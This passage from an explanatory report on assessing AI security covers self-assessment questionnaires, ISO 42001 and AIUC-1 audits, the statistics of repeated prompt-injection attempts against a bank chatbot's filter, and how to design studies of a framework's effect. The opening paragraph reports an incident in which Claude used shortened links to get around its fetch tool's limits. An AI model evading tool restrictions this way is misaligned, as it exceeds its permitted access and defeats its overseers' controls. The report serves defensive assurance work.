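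The proposed rule handles Anthropic's fourth kind of incident poorly. Claude's fetch tool already had limits, but the model used shortened links to get around them. This would have worked if the tool checked only the address it received and not the page the link led to. "Limit which pages the agent can fetch" would still be rated "full" on a coverage table, and a line-by-line audit might find nothing wrong with the sentence. Both tests show only that a framework lists a control, so somebody has to try to get past the control to find out whether it works.

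## Assessing an organisation and measuring the effect

The bank can attack its own chatbot to test its security, but its corporate customers usually can't, so they rely on someone else's assessment. That could range from the bank's own answers on a form to hostile testing by an outside firm.

| Assessment | Who checks | Evidence | How often | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ questionnaire (STAR for AI Level 1) | The organisation itself | Its written answers | At each submission | That the answers are true |
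| Valid-AI-ted badge | Grading software | The same answers | At each submission | That the controls exist |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Accredited certification body | Documents, and signs that the management system works | Every three years, with annual checks | That the chatbot resists attack |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Outside auditor, plus the grading software | An ISO or SOC 2 audit and the graded answers | With the underlying audit | That the auditor attacked the system |
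| AIUC-1 certificate | Accredited auditor, plus the company that owns the scheme | Policies, code, logs and attack tests | Annual audit, quarterly tests | That anything outside the chosen scope is secure |

None of these gives the bank a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### Self-assessment

The AI Controls Matrix comes with a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which now has 320 questions by Bregkou's count. The bank describes how it implements each control, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes the answers in its STAR Registry. No outsider audits the answers, but publishing them still has some value because a customer who later finds that one was false can hold the bank accountable for it.

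The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows an organisation to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps, a plan to fix them and target dates. This makes it easier to be honest about unfinished work, but a buyer who only counts the "yes" answers will miss the gaps.

Software called Valid-AI-ted can then grade the answers for completeness, clarity and governance maturity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). A bank could describe a filter completely and clearly even if it let through one attack in 50. In the original version for cloud services, applicants get a private score for each question. Members of the Cloud Security Alliance can resubmit as often as they like, and others up to ten times. The feedback helps an honest applicant improve a vague answer, but it also lets an applicant keep editing the text, without changing the system,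 until the answer passes.

### Outside audits

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then evaluates how well the system works in operation. Because this requires some knowledge of AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets competence requirements for auditors, along with rules on conflicts of interest and on defining what an audit covers. These rules should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare. Buyers still need to check a certificate's scope, because a bank could certify the team that runs its fraud model and leave out its chatbot.

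STAR for AI Level 2 now extends an audit to the controls in the matrix. When it launched in November 2025, an organisation needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor therefore examined the management system, but only software graded the answers about specific controls. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two holders.

The Cloud Security Alliance tightened its STAR for AI certification process in 2026. Its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) covers how certification bodies assess the matrix's controls as part of an ISO audit. Its *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds a maturity model, so auditors can score how well an organisation manages its controls. Its *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification.

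There are also more routes to Level 2 now. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 (an independent report on a service company's controls). A buyer should ask which route a supplier took and when.

Even a careful audit can rely on tests run by others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* advises auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, and to check that independent audits happen at least every 12 months. Such a record shows that someone tested the application, but the auditor should also read the results and check which version they apply to.

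ETSI refers assessors to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that specification as still in development in January 2026. A bank that wants an assessment without the specification has to agree with its assessor on who will test, what evidence will count and how often to repeat the work. The result will mean little to a customer who can't see that agreement, because the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks doesn't include a pass mark.

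Annual checks are also too slow for a chatbot whose model changes every few weeks. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for such systems, and ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. The bank could rerun its known attacks automatically after every update, but people would still have to look for new ones.

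### AIUC-1 and testing the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser, a security executive, describes it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* as having more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and privacy. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited as an auditor, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. These checks provide much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, although Sensiba has an interest in promoting the scheme.

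The auditor's part is closer to a conventional audit. The British standards organisation BSI assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. (The German agency behind AIC4 has the same initials.) *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI also launched its own schemes in October 2026, including one for the performance of language models. A buyer would need to check whether "performance" includes resistance to attack.

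AIUC's other roles create a conflict of interest. Zeltser points out that it writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps applicants find and fix gaps before it tests them, in a process that the Cloud Security Alliance says typically takes four to eight weeks. Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

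AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed. This argument is reasonable only for agents that AIUC also insures, and only if the possible payout is large compared with the income from certification.

AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier chooses what to certify. If the bank bought a certified agent and connected it to a payment tool that the auditor never saw, the certificate wouldn't cover the new risk. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

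### A prototype for third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessors from outside the organisation. It covers the overall quality of an AI project, of which security is only one part. The assessor first identifies who holds each of six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. The assessor then interviews them about each lifecycle stage and collects data, code and documents. Each topic gets two grades, one for the process and one for the outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

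The lowest overall result is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Security assessors should include the same result in their own assessments, because a bank that can't inspect its supplier's training data needs a way to record that. Otherwise the assessor might treat the missing evidence as a pass or a failure.

The team tried the process on a company's retired tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. A designer of the tagging tool described the work as "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool wanted information about its effects but had no way to get it.

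Six experts also heard a ten-minute presentation, and most considered the framework sound and usable. But they disagreed about how likely assessors were to make mistakes, and one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

This is early evidence that the interviews can reveal problems. But the researchers tested their own framework, and they didn't collect the data, performance results or documents needed to judge outcomes, so half of the grading was largely untested. They also had no comparison group, and an experienced manager might have learned the same things by talking to the same people. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over time.

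### Why a yes or no misleads

Suppose the bank's filter stops 98% of injected instructions. If a customer asks whether the bank has a control against prompt injection, the bank can truthfully say yes. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. About 87% of attackers who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once.

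| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

If the filter is ten times better, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, which takes little effort if a program sends them. Limiting attempts can help more. If the bank suspends an account after five blocked attacks, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of getting past the 2% filter. With ten accounts the chance is 64%, so the bank also has to make new accounts hard to open.

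Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. But the 2% might come from a few phrasings that always work, in which case repeating one that fails won't help the attacker. The bank should therefore record which attacks succeeded as well as how many.

A yes or no answer works much better for some ordinary controls. If the account-lookup tool correctly enforces the customer's login, it refuses the thousandth request for somebody else's balance for the same reason as the first. For controls that work only some of the time, the bank could report test results, for example: "On 3 November, outside testers made 1,000 attempts on version 4.2. The filter let through 20, and none revealed another customer's data."

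A report of zero successful attacks should also state the number of attempts. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, as with the hospital's sample of 300 patients. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Comparing a filter before and after a change

Now suppose the bank changes the filter and runs a new test. The results below are invented. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the results.

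| Attempts on each version | Got through before | Got through after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 10 (1%) | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) |
| 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 50 (1%) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) |

Chance could explain why the success rate halved in the smaller test, because the interval for the difference includes zero. The bank would need about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 2% to 1%.

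It could manage with fewer by testing both versions on the same attacks. Suppose the new filter blocks 12 of the 20 attacks that used to get through but lets through two that the old one blocked, so the total still falls from 20 to 10. If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The engineers can also see from the two new failures what the change made worse.

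These calculations assume that the attacks are independent. A thousand rewordings of 20 basic attacks provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks, so the bank should report both the number of basic attacks and the total number of versions tested. It should also run each attack several times if the filter or model can respond differently to identical text.

The test should also include ordinary messages, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the new filter stops half the remaining attacks but rejects 3% of genuine customers' questions, the bank may decide against it. The engineers shouldn't see the test attacks beforehand, since they could tune the filter to those examples. Skilled testers should also try to beat the new version specifically, because a real attacker will adapt to it.

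### Whether adopting a framework reduces harm

Passing an assessment doesn't show that a framework led to fewer successful attacks. The best-known evidence comes from older schemes for general cybersecurity.

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. HITRUST, a scheme many US healthcare organisations use, reported that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in 2024.

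Both figures are encouraging, but neither shows how much the scheme itself achieved. HITRUST's figure also covers only certified environments, which may be just part of an organisation. If a hospital had ten separate environments, each with a 0.59% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be about 6%. Comparing 0.59% with the breach rate for whole hospitals would overstate the scheme's effect.

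The larger problem is selection bias, which arises when organisations that adopt a scheme already differ from those that don't. Suppose 500 companies have strong security teams and a 2% yearly chance of a breach, while another 500 have weak teams and a 10% chance. A new certificate has no effect on breaches, but 80% of the companies with strong teams get it and only 20% of those with weak teams do.

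| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

Certified companies have 57% fewer breaches even though the certificate did nothing. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences such as size and security budget, but it's harder to measure how seriously managers take security.

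Studies of individual controls are somewhat more useful because they show which parts of a scheme might matter. In a 2023 review, Woods and Seymour found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers was consistently the most effective measure, followed by quick patching. The first result supports removing tools that an agent doesn't need. They also found that results depended more on how an organisation implemented a control than on whether it had one. Multi-factor login, for example, protected individual accounts but did less for an organisation that applied it inconsistently. This is another reason to distrust a checklist that only records whether controls exist.

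Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attacks on organisations that have adopted an AI security framework and attacks on similar organisations that haven't. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had no evidence of being usable or effective.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that 86% of the 50 AI security providers in its survey had heard of EN 304 223, and half referred to the standard or the UK code when creating or selling services. These companies sell security, so their answers don't show how many of their customers follow the standard. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, less than two weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents may have meant the earlier technical specification.

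In the survey, penetration testing was among the three most common services for every part of the UK code, while services for the end of a system's life were more limited or experimental. A bank, for example, may find it easier to hire someone to penetration-test its chatbot than to check that a retired agent no longer has access to its systems.

### A study that could measure the effect

A fair study would choose at random which organisations adopt the framework first. For example, researchers could recruit 200 lenders that run chatbots and want help with EN 304 223, then help half of them immediately and the rest a year later. Every lender would have volunteered, so motivation should be similar in both groups. Lenders that share a chatbot supplier should be in the same group, because a fix for one would probably reach the others.

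Counting real breaches wouldn't work well as the main measure. If 4% of lenders had a breach each year and the framework halved that, the researchers would need about 1,140 lenders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The framework might even appear harmful, since lenders that started reading their logs would discover more attacks.

Instead, outside testers could attack every chatbot before the help began and again a year later, without knowing which lenders had received it. They would make the same number of attempts on each chatbot, including attacks that the framework's guidance doesn't describe. The main result would be whether the testers obtained a dummy customer's data or a loan verdict that the lender's rules forbid. If that happened at 60% of the lenders still waiting and 40% of those that had received help, about 95 lenders in each group would be enough to detect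 the difference, so 200 lenders in total would leave a small margin.

The researchers should compare all the lenders offered help, including those that never finished the work, with all the lenders still waiting. Leaving out the lenders that gave up would bring back selection bias, because they probably had weaker security teams. This comparison would measure the effect of offering help with the framework, which a government or trade association would need to know before paying for it.

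The lenders waiting for help might improve on their own, which would make the effect look smaller. The testers might use different attacks than real criminals would, so the researchers should record real incidents as a secondary measure. A new generation of models could change the results, so the researchers would need to repeat at least part of the study every year or two.

If randomisation proved impossible, researchers might be able to use a legal threshold instead. Suppose a supervisor required the framework only for lenders with at least 250 staff. Researchers could compare lenders just above the threshold with those just below it, since the two groups would probably be similar in most other ways. They would have to check that lenders weren't staying below 250 staff to avoid the rule, and the result might not apply to a ten-person lender or a multinational bank.
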